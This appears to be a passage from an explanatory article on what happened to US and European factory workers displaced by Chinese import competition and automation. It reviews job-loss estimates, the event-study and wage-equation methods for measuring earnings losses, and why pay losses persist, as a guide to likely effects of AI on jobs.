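# What happened to factory workers who lost their jobs to trade and automation, and what it implies for AI

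## What happened to factory jobs, and who counts as a displaced worker

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the employer closes, cuts staff or abolishes the position, rather than because of anything the worker did. A machinist who loses a job of 15 years when the plant shuts is displaced, but one who quits or is fired for stealing tools is not. People fired for poor work might have earned less later anyway, so including them in a study could make the effect of job loss look larger than it is. Researchers therefore look for mass layoffs, which are large cuts in one employer's workforce over a short time. If a plant with 500 workers lets 200 of them go within a year, very few can have lost their jobs because of personal failings.

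Imports and machines have eliminated a great many factory jobs in rich countries over the past half-century, and researchers have used tax and payroll records to follow the workers for years afterwards. Economists now turn to this evidence because AI can do a growing share of the tasks in office and professional jobs, and it is too soon for anyone to have followed workers displaced by AI for ten or twenty years. Factory decline is the best-documented case of many people quickly losing the kind of work they knew.

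### The fall in factory employment

US manufacturing employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). By June 2019 it had fallen by about a third, to 12.8 million. Most of the decline came after 2000. RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018) puts the drop from 1979 to 2000 at only 12 percent. Yearly BLS figures show 17.3 million factory jobs in 2000, 13.9 million in 2007 (before the financial crisis had cut many jobs) and 11.5 million in 2010.

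Some of those jobs came back during the 2010s, but far from all. Manufacturing employment was 12.65 million in September 2026, according to *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service. The official count has risen slightly during 2026, but Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, doubts this increase because a rival count by the payroll company ADP is essentially flat, and blue-collar employment has hardly recovered even in the official series.

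Manufacturing's share of all jobs has a different history, and it is easy to mix the two up. The share peaked at 39 percent of nonfarm employment in January 1944 and was down to 8.6 percent by June 2015, according to Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China Shock*. But until the late 1970s the number of factory jobs was still growing. Other industries simply grew faster. A falling share, in other words, does not show that anybody lost a job. For the period after 2000, when share and number fell together, the most detailed figures come from Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, who linked census, tax and payroll records for 43 states. In their sample manufacturing provided 14.2 percent of private payroll jobs in 2000 and 9.2 percent in 2019. (The BLS figures for the whole country are a little lower, 13.1 and 8.5 percent.)

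These were good jobs for people without a degree, partly because manufacturing industries tended to pay more for workers of the same ability. Economists call the extra pay such workers get in an industry, compared with the average industry, the industry wage premium. If a forklift driver would earn $20 an hour in an average industry, the same driver would earn $22 in an industry with a premium of 10 percent and $18 in one with a premium of minus 10 percent. Moving from the higher-paying industry to the lower-paying one would therefore cut the driver's pay by $4 an hour. Autor and colleagues found that in 2000, 83 percent of manufacturing workers without a four-year degree were in industries with an above-average premium, compared with 37 percent of such workers outside manufacturing. A factory worker who had to leave the sector therefore stood a good chance of a pay cut even if all their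 skills carried over.

### Machines and imports

Automation and import competition are the two most discussed causes of factory job losses. When a machine takes over tasks that people did, the factory may well stay open and produce more with fewer workers. Import competition puts the whole plant at risk because the product is made elsewhere, so even workers whose tasks no machine can do may lose their jobs. Factory closures account for a large part of the jobs lost to Chinese competition.

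The China shock is the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports and its effects on competing industries abroad. Its timing is clearest in China's share of US manufacturing absorption. Absorption is roughly all the manufactured goods the country uses (American factories' shipments plus imports, minus exports). Most of the rise in China's share came between 2000 and 2007. Autor and colleagues give the share as 0.7 percent in 1991, 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, after which it levelled off.

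Few people saw this coming. In 1989, as Autor and colleagues recall, the Wall Street Journal predicted that Zimbabwe would be among the leaders in growth over the next 25 years and China among the laggards. China's market reforms then sped up in the 1990s. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and at about the same time the United States made permanent the normal tariff treatment that Congress had previously renewed each year. This removed the risk of a sharp tariff increase, though it didn't lower any tariff. *Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations* (Caliendo and Parro, 2022) cites an estimate that the average US tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from 4 to 31 percent if a renewal had failed.

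When an American industry shrinks, it is usually hard to tell whether imports hurt it or whether it was already failing and imports filled the gap. The first explanation is much easier for researchers to test in this case because the surge in imports came mostly from changes inside China, beginning with its reforms.

The damage was large in the United States and the United Kingdom, where imports from China grew and exports to China did not grow much. It was smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which sold a lot more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large import growth gained jobs, partly because many of the imports were components that Japanese factories used.

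### How many jobs the China shock removed

Estimates of US job losses range from about 0.55 million, in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019), to 2.4 million, in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016). The second paper contains four totals, each counting something different.

| Source | Years | Jobs counted | Jobs lost |
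|---|---|---|---|
| Caliendo and colleagues | 2000–2007 | Manufacturing, after the whole economy has adjusted | 0.55 million |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, direct competition only | 0.56 million |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | Manufacturing, with links between suppliers and customers | 0.985 million |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | All industries, with the same links | 1.98 million |
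| Acemoglu and colleagues | 1999–2011 | All industries, from comparing local labour markets | 2.4 million |

The direct count covers industries whose own products compete with Chinese goods, but their suppliers lose jobs too. American iron-ore mines sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, mainly steel mills, so when a mill loses orders to imports, it buys less ore and the mines cut jobs. Counting the losses along all such supply chains nearly doubles the total within manufacturing and adds about as many lost jobs again outside it.

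For the last total, Acemoglu and colleagues compared commuting zones, groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. The standard analysis uses 722 of them. This comparison includes jobs lost indirectly, such as when a restaurant closes because laid-off workers stop eating out. It would also include new hiring by local employers that did not compete with imports, which in theory should have offset some of the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for that hiring and found an effect close to zero.

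Only the first three rows of the table are about factory jobs. The two papers' estimates of those losses are similar as shares of the fall in manufacturing employment. Caliendo and colleagues' 0.55 million jobs is 16 percent of the fall from 2000 to 2007, and Acemoglu and colleagues' 0.985 million is about 17 percent of the fall from 1999 to 2011. The papers disagree mainly about the rest of the economy. In Caliendo and colleagues' model, construction, shops and services grew as manufacturing shrank, while Acemoglu and colleagues found further losses outside manufacturing.

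A less obvious problem is that comparing places shows only relative effects. An essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, gives an example based on the best-known local study, which Autor, Dorn and Hanson published in 2013. It compares two commuting zones, each with 200,000 people of working age and 20,000 factory workers in 2000. The first is at the 90th percentile of trade exposure (how much of the growth in Chinese imports was in the industries it started with) and the second is at the 10th. The study implies that by 2007 the first zone would have about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the second. That gap could mean that the first zone lost 2,700 factory workers and the second lost none, but it could equally mean that the first lost 1,700 and the second gained 1,000.

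To get a national total from such gaps, researchers have to assume how much China affected the least exposed places. Caliendo and Parro show that if that effect is assumed to be zero, the 2013 estimates imply that China caused about 55 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment from 2000 to 2007. That is more than three times the 16 percent from the model they built with Dvorkin, which calculates the effect in every place. But the model also relies on assumptions about how readily workers move and how long they stay out of work. Autor and colleagues report in *Places versus people* that their worker records fit better with models in which people move less and joblessness lasts longer.

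Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) give a middle estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. They attribute about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, or 1.5 to 2 million jobs, to China. The share and the job count are inconsistent, because BLS figures show a fall of 3.4 million over those years, and a quarter of that is 0.85 million.

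Trade seems to account for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the factory jobs lost, though the local comparisons suggest the share could be higher. Even if it were 55 percent, nearly half the decline would have other causes. Automation doesn't explain all of the rest, because recessions also did lasting damage. Manufacturing employment fell in each of the five recessions between 1979 and 2019 and never fully recovered from any of them.

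### What economists expected around 2000

Two million jobs is about 1.5 percent of the roughly 130 million that the United States had in 2000. If the people who lost them could easily move to other jobs, the harm would be slight for everybody, and economists more or less expected this. According to *The China Shock*, by Autor and colleagues, the consensus at the time was that trade had not been a major cause of falling factory employment or rising wage inequality, and that workers who lost jobs to imports could readily find work in other regions. Economists also thought that any effect on pay would fall on low-skill workers in general, not specifically on those whose industries faced the imports.

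The last point follows if a sewing-machine operator can take any job that needs a similar level of skill. No employer could then pay sewing-machine operators much less than other people with that skill, because the operators would leave. When garment factories closed, the operators would spread out into warehouses, kitchens and other factories across the country. Wages for that whole class of worker would fall a little, but no town would end up with a lasting shortage of jobs.

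There was evidence for this view. Most trade after the Second World War had been between countries with similar incomes, which limited the harm to any one group. Trade had grown fastest relative to rich countries' economies in the 1970s, before the big rise in wage inequality. Manufacturers were also hiring more skilled workers even as their wages rose, which looked like the effect of new technology. In 1995 the economist Richard Freeman asked whether American wages were "being set in Beijing", and the answer was an emphatic no.

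But the evidence for this consensus came from decades without an import surge of this size or speed, and some older findings cast doubt on its assumption that workers would move to new jobs and places. Research from 1993 showed that workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers who did not, and work from 2000 found that less-educated people were unlikely to leave places in a downturn.

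### The sector, the place and the person

Suppose a furniture plant closes and 400 people lose their jobs. Ten years later, a new hospital and a supermarket in the same commuting zone employ 450. Furniture making has shrunk for good, but the area has more jobs than before. We still don't know what happened to the 400 workers, because the hospital may have hired nurses who were still at school when the plant closed.

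After the China shock, manufacturing employment in the exposed commuting zones kept falling until at least 2019, when the data end. Total employment there had recovered by 2013, as Autor and colleagues show in their 2025 essay, but the people who had worked in the factories in 2000 did not, on average, recover. These findings are consistent with a small gain for the country as a whole. In Caliendo and colleagues' model, growth in Chinese imports raised American living standards by 0.2 percent.

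A factory can also shrink without displacing anyone, if it stops hiring school-leavers and lets its older workers retire. According to the same essay, a drop in the number of young people entering manufacturing accounts for 56 percent of the long-term decline. The totals in the table above therefore count missing jobs, and the number of people who lost a job to Chinese competition could be a good deal smaller.

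A subsidy that brings a new employer to a hard-hit town helps the town, but it may do little for a 55-year-old former machinist if the employer prefers younger applicants. Retraining money goes to the workers themselves, who can take their new skills to another town. Those who stay may find that no local employer needs those skills.

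## How the cost of losing a job is measured

The cost of losing a job, called the earnings loss, is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the same worker would have earned by keeping the job. Payroll records contain the actual earnings. Researchers can't observe what the worker would have earned, so they estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

A simple comparison of workers' pay before and after they lose their jobs can understate the loss, because it leaves out the raises they would have received. Suppose a group of machinists earned an average of $40,000 a year until their plant closed in 2001, and $36,000 in 2006, with both figures adjusted for inflation. Their pay fell by $4,000. Over the same period, the pay of similar workers at plants that stayed open rose from $42,000 to $48,000. The machinists had always earned $2,000 less than those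 workers, so without the closure they would probably have earned $46,000 in 2006. Their earnings loss that year is therefore $10,000, more than twice the fall in their pay.

The gap between the two methods is just as large in real data. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) studied people who left shrinking firms in Pennsylvania. Those who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned $2,108 less in 1986 than they had averaged in the late 1970s. Workers who kept their jobs gained $3,095 over the same years, so compared with those workers, the displaced workers lost $5,203.

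### The standard method

Most later researchers have followed the Pennsylvania study's design, with variations:

1. Select workers with stable jobs, usually people who have spent at least three or six years with one employer.
2. Find the ones who left during a mass layoff, usually defined as a fall of at least 30 percent in the employer's workforce. Many studies leave out employers with fewer than 50 workers, because a few departures there would count as a mass layoff.
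3. Choose a comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs.
4. Track the earnings of both groups for several years before and after the layoff.

The years before the job loss matter because earnings often start to fall while the worker still has the job, for example through lost overtime or temporary layoffs. In Pennsylvania, workers' earnings were already about $1,000 a quarter below the expected level just before they left. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), an earlier paper on the same data, Jacobson and colleagues calculated that their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had had only one year of prior earnings.

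Researchers then estimate an event-study equation, which in its basic form is:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + βXᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker i earns in year t.
- αᵢ is the worker effect, a constant for each person. It absorbs lasting differences between people, such as the machinists' steady $2,000 gap.
- λₜ is the year effect, the change in earnings that everybody shares. In the example it is the $6,000 rise by 2006.
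- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if year t is k years after worker i lost the job, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are years before the loss. For the comparison group it is always 0.
- δₖ is the earnings loss k years after the layoff, and the set of these coefficients is the main result. For the machinists, δ₅ is −$10,000.
- βXᵢₜ adjusts for characteristics that change over time, mainly age, and uᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

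If the comparison is fair, the coefficients for years well before the layoff should be close to zero, because nothing had yet happened to set the groups apart. This check is useful but incomplete, because two groups whose pay moved together for five years could still have diverged later without any layoff.

### Losses in Pennsylvania, Connecticut and the whole United States

Jacobson and colleagues followed 6,435 displaced workers, all with at least six years at their firm. In the first year after leaving, these workers earned about 40 percent less than expected. After five years they still earned about a quarter less than expected, and their earnings recovered little after the third year.

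The job market in Pennsylvania was weak in the early 1980s, especially in the west of the state, where unemployment was above 10 percent. Someone who lost a job in Pittsburgh in 1982 had an estimated earnings loss of 34 percent in the fifth year, compared with 19 percent for someone who lost a job in Philadelphia in 1985. Workers also did better in Connecticut, where *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found an initial loss of more than 30 percent that shrank to at most 15 percent after six years. In both states the losses were concentrated among people who claimed unemployment benefits, and the Pennsylvania sample contained unusually many of them.

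The best evidence on the effect of recessions comes from a national study, *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011). It used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, and 15 to 20 percent less between ten and twenty years later. Men laid off in an expansion earned 25 percent less at first and about 10 percent less in the long run.

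Davis and von Wachter also added up the losses over 20 years, discounting future losses at 5 percent a year, so that a dollar lost ten years after the layoff counts as about 61 cents. By this measure, a layoff cost 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For the more recent layoffs, they had to extrapolate part of the 20 years. The unemployment rate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in losses between layoff years.

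Studies disagree about how much workers lose when they are laid off in good times. Couch, Placzek and Nicholas Jolly compared Connecticut layoffs in recessions and in better years, and found negligible long-term losses in the better years, according to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news service. Davis and von Wachter's 10 percent figure is probably the better guide to the country as a whole, because it comes from national records of layoffs over a quarter of a century. But a strong local economy clearly helps laid-off workers a great deal.

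### Differences between countries

Comparing published studies of job loss from different countries can be misleading. Estimates of the loss for France alone range from 16 to 36 percent. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied one design to payroll records from seven countries and found that displaced workers lose more in Italy than in Denmark, whereas comparing two existing studies suggests the opposite.

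The study covers workers aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years at a workplace with 50 or more employees. It pairs each displaced worker with one of the same sex and industry who was not displaced at that time and had similar earnings, age, tenure and employer size. The table gives the differences between the two groups. Someone counts as employed in a year if they earned anything that year, and the wage column covers only people with jobs.

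| Country | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Employment after 5 years | Daily wage after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
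| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Wage losses in Italy and Portugal are similar to those in France and Sweden, but earnings losses are much larger because many more people who lose their jobs remain out of work. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people who left work for good account for 75 to 80 percent of the fall in employment, and women were more likely than men to leave. Spain's records of job losses begin in 2007, so its figures include the financial crisis but not the boom before it, and they may overstate how much worse losses are in Spain in an ordinary year.

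In a working-paper version, Bertheau and colleagues reported that countries' use of active labour market policies, such as job-search help and training, predicts a significant part of the differences in earnings losses between countries. This is suggestive, but seven countries are far too few to separate the effect of these policies from the effects of other differences between countries such as Denmark and Spain.

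### Time without work and lower pay afterwards

A displaced worker can lose earnings by being out of work, by working fewer hours or by earning less per hour. Most payroll records contain only total earnings, but Washington State also requires employers to report hours. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used the state's records to separate the effect of lost hours from that of lower hourly pay. They studied people who lost jobs during the Great Recession that they had held for at least six years. Nearly all of the first year's loss came from lost hours. After five years, these workers were earning 16 percent less than a comparison group, and about 70 percent of that gap came from lower hourly pay.

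Jacobson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Pennsylvania without data on hours. Virtually all the workers in their sample had found stable work within six quarters of leaving their jobs, and by then they had lost about $20,000 each. If their losses continued at about $6,000 a year until they were 65, the total would be about $80,000 (discounted to its value at the time). So even if unemployment caused all of the early loss, it would explain only a quarter of the total. That share depends on the projection. Over the nine years the study covers, from three years before the layoff to six years after, the total loss was about $50,000, and unemployment could explain up to 40 percent of it.

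Both studies also leave out people who stopped working altogether. The Washington sample includes only workers with some earnings in every calendar year. Jacobson and colleagues dropped the roughly 25 percent of long-serving leavers who never appeared in Pennsylvania's payroll records again, because they could not tell who was jobless and who had moved to Ohio or started a business. Counting all of these leavers as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points, so the true figure must be somewhere between the two estimates.

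Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2019) found in *Job-to-Job Flows and the Consequences of Job Separations* that the key predictor of a person's earnings loss is how long they go without a job, and that displacement itself matters much less. They also found that displaced workers are no more likely to have a long jobless spell than other people who leave an employer and don't return. People with the worst prospects probably take longest to find work, so poor prospects may partly explain both the long search and the large loss. The link between time out of work and earnings loss therefore doesn't show that finding work faster would prevent most of the loss.

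### Does the comparison group exaggerate the loss?

Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept the same job until at least the end of 1986. Few careers are that secure, since a person who keeps a job this year may well lose it three years from now. Leaving such people out means comparing displaced workers with an unusually lucky group.

Pawel Krolikowski (2017) illustrates the problem in *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings*, using a simulation of 10,000 workers who each earn 10 per period. In every period, each worker has a 15 percent chance of losing their job, and those who do always find another at the same wage one period later. A job loss therefore costs a worker 10 in earnings and nothing afterwards. But the standard method shows a further loss of 1.5 in every later period, because it compares displaced workers, who still have a 15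 percent chance of losing 10 each period, with a group in which nobody ever loses a job.

Krolikowski compared the two approaches using a long-running US household survey. Both gave a loss of about 30 percent at the time of the layoff. Compared with people who were never displaced, laid-off workers had recovered almost none of that loss after ten years. When the comparison group could include people who lost jobs in other years, the loss could no longer be distinguished from zero after eight years. Krolikowski's full paper, *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2017), puts the long-run loss at 25 percent with the standard approach and as little as 5 percent with the alternative.

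This is the most serious criticism of the early estimates, but 5 percent is probably too low. One layoff often leads to another, because displaced workers tend to find less stable jobs. Davis and von Wachter report that this instability lasts for up to ten years. If the first layoff caused the later ones, the pay lost in the later layoffs is part of the cost of the first, and the alternative approach leaves it out. In Krolikowski's other simulations, the alternative approach gave a lower bound on the true loss. The survey also groups people who were fired with people who were laid off.

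Large losses appear even in studies that don't require comparison workers to have lifelong job security. Davis and von Wachter's comparison workers had to stay with their employer for only three years, and the long-run loss was still 10 to 20 percent. The European comparison workers could also change employers. Bertheau and colleagues found that requiring them to stay with one employer can double the estimated loss, so the figures in the table above avoid most of this exaggeration.

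An even looser comparison group, which includes people who quit or lost their jobs outside a mass layoff, cuts the estimated losses in the national US data by about a quarter. Davis and von Wachter think this group is too loose, since many of those people also lost earnings when they left, and tests that avoid the problem give results close to the original estimates.

### Do employers lay off the weaker workers first?

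If a firm lays off its least productive people, their earnings might have fallen behind even if they had kept their jobs. The worker effect in the equation corrects for this only if the earnings difference is constant. It accounts for somebody who always earns $2,000 less than their colleagues, but not for somebody whose pay was about to stagnate. Jacobson and colleagues therefore gave each worker an individual earnings growth trend as well as an individual level, and the estimated loss became slightly larger.

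A stronger test compares the earnings of everyone who worked at a firm before a mass layoff, including those who stayed, with earnings at other firms. The employer's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect the result, because the comparison includes the whole workforce. Suppose 40 percent of the workers leave in the layoff, and average earnings across the whole group fall by $4,000 relative to other firms. If those who stayed lost nothing, those who left lost an average of $10,000. Davis and von Wachter report that this approach gives results very similar to those of the standard method in the national data.

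When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with coworkers who had kept their jobs at the same firm, the estimated loss fell by about 20 percent, mainly because those coworkers had lost pay too. Which figure to use depends on the question, since the lower one measures the cost of being the one who had to leave and the higher one is closer to the full cost of the firm's decline.

People also quit during mass layoffs, and payroll records usually don't show who did. Birinci, Park and See (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, used Canadian records that give the reason for each departure and found that people who quit differ sharply from those who were laid off. For the United States, Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, matched payroll records to a survey that asked people why they left. They found that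 earnings after a mass layoff varied a lot depending on why people left, but after they corrected for the mix of reasons, the average loss was close to the standard estimate.

### How far the results apply to other workers

The workers in these studies had been in their jobs longer than most people who lose one. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that workers with that much seniority made up about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally in the early 1980s. Employers in the United States lay off roughly 9 million people every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of these job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial hardship.

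Workers with shorter tenure lost less, but even those with less than three years at their firm had noticeable losses. Over the two decades after losing their jobs, men with at least six years' tenure lost 2.0 years' worth of earnings, compared with 1.7 years' worth for all men with at least three. Women with at least three years' tenure lost 1.5 years' worth, so the losses were not limited to men. Long-serving factory workers resemble the people in the samples, so the larger estimates fit them better than they fit newly hired shop assistants.

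Losses can also vary widely around the average within the same group. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimated a separate loss for each worker affected by plant closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005, using a benchmark built from the earnings of up to 20 similar people. The most common outcome was a total loss of only three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter of the workers ended up earning more than their benchmark. A fairly small number of workers with catastrophic losses raised the average loss.

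The United States may not have the same pattern, since Davis and von Wachter cite American evidence that the median loss is about as large as the average. In Germany, it was hard to predict who would have large losses. Age, education, sex and the other characteristics on record before the closure explained less than 20 percent of the variation in losses, and workers from the same plant with identical records often had very different outcomes.

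## Why the pay loss lasts

Most displaced workers find another job, but many earn less for years. Suppose a machinist earned $30 an hour until the plant closed and earns about $27 five years later. The new employer may pay everyone less than the old one did. The machinist's skills may be worth little outside that plant, industry or occupation, or the old job may have been an unusually good match for the machinist. A long spell without work may also have reduced the machinist's pay. Retraining can help with some of these causes but not others, so it matters which account for most of the loss.

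Lachowska and colleagues found that shorter hours reduced laid-off workers' earnings in Washington State mainly in the first year. Five years after the layoff, they were working only about an hour a week less than expected, but their hourly pay had hardly recovered from an initial fall of about 12 percent.

### How researchers separate workers from employers

Some employers pay more than others for the same work. This employer premium is like the industry wage premium, but for a single employer. A plant's average pay doesn't measure this premium, because a plant with high wages may just employ more capable people.

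Researchers get around this with matched employer-employee data, which identify the worker and the employer in every job, so they can track how pay changes when people move. Suppose welders' pay falls by about 10 percent on average when they move from plant A to plant B, and rises by about 10 percent when they move from B to A. The welders are the same people before and after the move, so the difference probably comes from the plants.

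The usual wage equation, which the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced in 1999, applies this idea to everyone who changes employer:

ln wᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + λₜ + βXᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

- ln wᵢₜ is the natural logarithm of worker i's wage in year t. Economists measure differences in logarithms in log points, which are close to percentages when the difference is small. A fall of 10 log points is a fall of 9.5 percent.
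- αᵢ is the worker effect, the part of pay that the worker takes along to any employer.
- ψⱼ is the employer effect, the premium that worker i's current employer, j, pays to its whole workforce.
- λₜ, βXᵢₜ and uᵢₜ are the year effect, the adjustment for age and similar characteristics, and the unexplained remainder, as in the event-study equation.

When a worker moves from A to B, the worker effect stays the same, so their pay should change by ψ_B − ψ_A, apart from general wage growth. If a displaced worker's pay falls by more than that, the lower premium cannot explain the whole loss.

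*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) lists the strong assumptions behind the equation. An employer's premium must be the same percentage for all its workers, wages must not depend on a worker's past jobs, and no unmeasured factor can affect both people's choice of employer and their pay. Still, the equation works very well for ordinary job changers in Washington. Lachowska and colleagues sorted the moves of 1.46 million of them by the premiums of the old and new employers. On average, moving to an employer with a premium 25 log points higher raised pay by 22 log points. Displaced workers who made the same kind of move ended up earning only what they had before.

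### Lost matches in Washington State

To find out what else the displaced workers had lost, Lachowska and colleagues estimated a match effect for each pairing of a worker and an employer. For example, a worker who would earn $25 an hour at an average employer would be expected to earn $27.50 at a plant with a 10 percent premium. If the worker averages $30 there, after an adjustment for years of service, the extra $2.50 is the match effect. The worker may earn more because their abilities fit the job especially well, or because the firm's pay rules happen to favour them.

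The study compares 2,690 displaced workers with 13,290 people who kept their jobs. Five years after the layoff, the displaced workers' hourly pay was 11.5 log points below the expected level. The table splits this loss into parts and shows roughly what each would mean for someone who would otherwise earn $30 an hour.

| Source of the loss | Log points | Share of the loss | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
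| Lower employer premium | 2.0 | 17% | $0.57 |
| Lost match | 6.5 | 57% | $1.85 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 26% | $0.84 |
| Total | 11.5 | 100% | $3.26 |

"Everything else" includes the extra pay that came with seniority, and any harm to the worker's reputation if new employers take a layoff as a sign of low ability. This part of the loss is large in the first year and then shrinks, as expected when workers regain seniority.

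The employer premium accounts for a small share of the pay loss because 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to employers in the same fifth of the premium ranking or a higher one. Their new employers generally paid just as well, but they themselves earned less. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that because people tend to leave jobs that don't suit them, those who have stayed for six years or more probably have an unusually good match, which is hard to replace. The displaced workers showed no sign of finding better matches over the five years.

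But the match effect is whatever is left after the wage equation accounts for other factors, so it can include losses that have little to do with how well a worker and an employer fit. The Washington wage equation has no term for occupation. If a machinist becomes a salesperson at an employer that pays an equally high premium, some of the pay cut will probably count as a lost match, even though the machinist could have earned the old wage in any machine shop that was hiring.

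### Lower-paying employers in Germany

Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) reach a very different conclusion from German records in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*. They find that displaced workers' wages stay low mainly because the workers move to lower-paying firms. They applied the standard method, with matched pairs as in the seven-country study, to full-time male workers in West Germany aged 24 to 50 with at least three years' tenure.

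Daily wages fell by 8 to 9 percent relative to the comparison group, and the gap was still about 6 percent many years later. The average employer premium fell by about 6 log points and hardly recovered over 15 years. The researchers estimate that lower premiums explain roughly 75 percent of the wage loss.

Men who had worked for the highest-paying fifth of employers in the sample lost more than 10 log points of premium, and their wages stayed down by slightly more than that. Men from the lowest-paying fifth lost no premium, and their wages recovered. This is strong evidence that the employer matters, because losses of general skill or reputation should have hurt both groups. Schmieder and colleagues also found that workers with low earning power lost more of the premium than better-paid workers from the same workplace.

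Pay premiums tend to be higher where each worker produces more, which suggests that employers are mostly sharing their profits. If the premiums instead compensated for dangerous or unpleasant work, a worker who lost one would not be much worse off.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from where the workers started and where they ended up. Compared with the Germans, more of the Washington workers had lost jobs at low-premium employers, so they had less premium to lose. Schmieder and colleagues recalculated their result as if the German workers had made the same mix of moves as the Washington workers, and the premium's share of the loss fell from about 75 to about 50 percent. With the German mix of moves, the Washington share rose from about 15 percent to just over 30. (The Washington figure here refers to pay two years after the layoff, so it differs a little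 from the 17 percent in the table.)

That leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. Even when workers in the two places made the same kind of move, those in Washington lost more than the change in premium would predict, especially if they came from low-paying employers. Lachowska and colleagues found that differences in the samples or the statistical model were not responsible.

They speculate that German vocational training is the reason. A German toolmaker can show any employer a formal qualification, whereas an American who learned on the job may have skills that only the old employer recognises. Schmieder and colleagues point instead to the depth of the 2008 recession, when the Washington workers lost their jobs. Researchers who repeated part of the analysis in Ohio also found that the employer played a small role, while studies of other European countries have found a large one.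 This pattern fits the training explanation somewhat better, though two states are weak evidence about the whole United States.

Even in the United States, losing an employer's pay premium probably matters more for factory workers in a shrinking industry than the Washington average suggests. Only 28 percent of the displaced workers in Washington came from manufacturing, and most displaced workers overall found employers with premiums at least as high as before. The 30 percent who dropped to a lower fifth of the employer ranking lost 29 log points of hourly pay, or about a quarter, and the lower premium accounted for nearly two-thirds of that loss. Factory workers in a shrinking industry are probably more likely to end up in this group, because most start in industries with above-average pay and few similar employers will be hiring if the whole industry is cutting jobs.

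### Moving down to a lower-paying occupation

Workers can also lose pay by leaving their occupation. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) covers 24,920 people in a US survey who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and had since found full-time work. Between 46 and 67 percent had changed occupation, depending on how finely the survey's categories divide occupations.

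Changing occupation led to a larger pay loss only when the new occupation paid less. In the study's reference group (white male graduates who lost their jobs outside a recession), those who returned to the same occupation earned about 5 percent less than before, and those who moved to a higher-paying one lost no more than that. Those who moved to a lower-paying one lost about 17 percent. A study by Ljubica Nedelkoska, Frank Neffke and Simon Wiederhold also found that the direction of the change in skills affects earnings over time, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna.

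Moves to lower-paying jobs mostly lasted. People who had lost their jobs more than two years before the survey were about as likely to be in a lower-paying occupation as those who had lost them more recently. Huckfeldt also used a household survey that follows people for longer. In that survey, workers who stayed in their occupation recovered within about four years, while the hourly pay of those who changed occupation was still about 10 percent below the expected level after ten years.

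These comparisons probably overstate how much changing occupations lowers pay by itself. A machinist who can't get hired at any machine shop may be less skilled than one who can, and might have lost pay in any job.

The losses from changing occupation and from changing employer also overlap, so the shares from different studies can't be added together. If a machinist becomes a guard at a low-paying security firm, Huckfeldt's method attributes the pay cut to the change of occupation, while the German method attributes much of it to the change of employer. Schmieder and colleagues found that changes of occupation and industry reduce wages largely because people who make them end up at lower-paying employers. They also cite a Portuguese study that measured employers and job titles together and found that both contribute to the loss.

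### When the old occupation requires new skills

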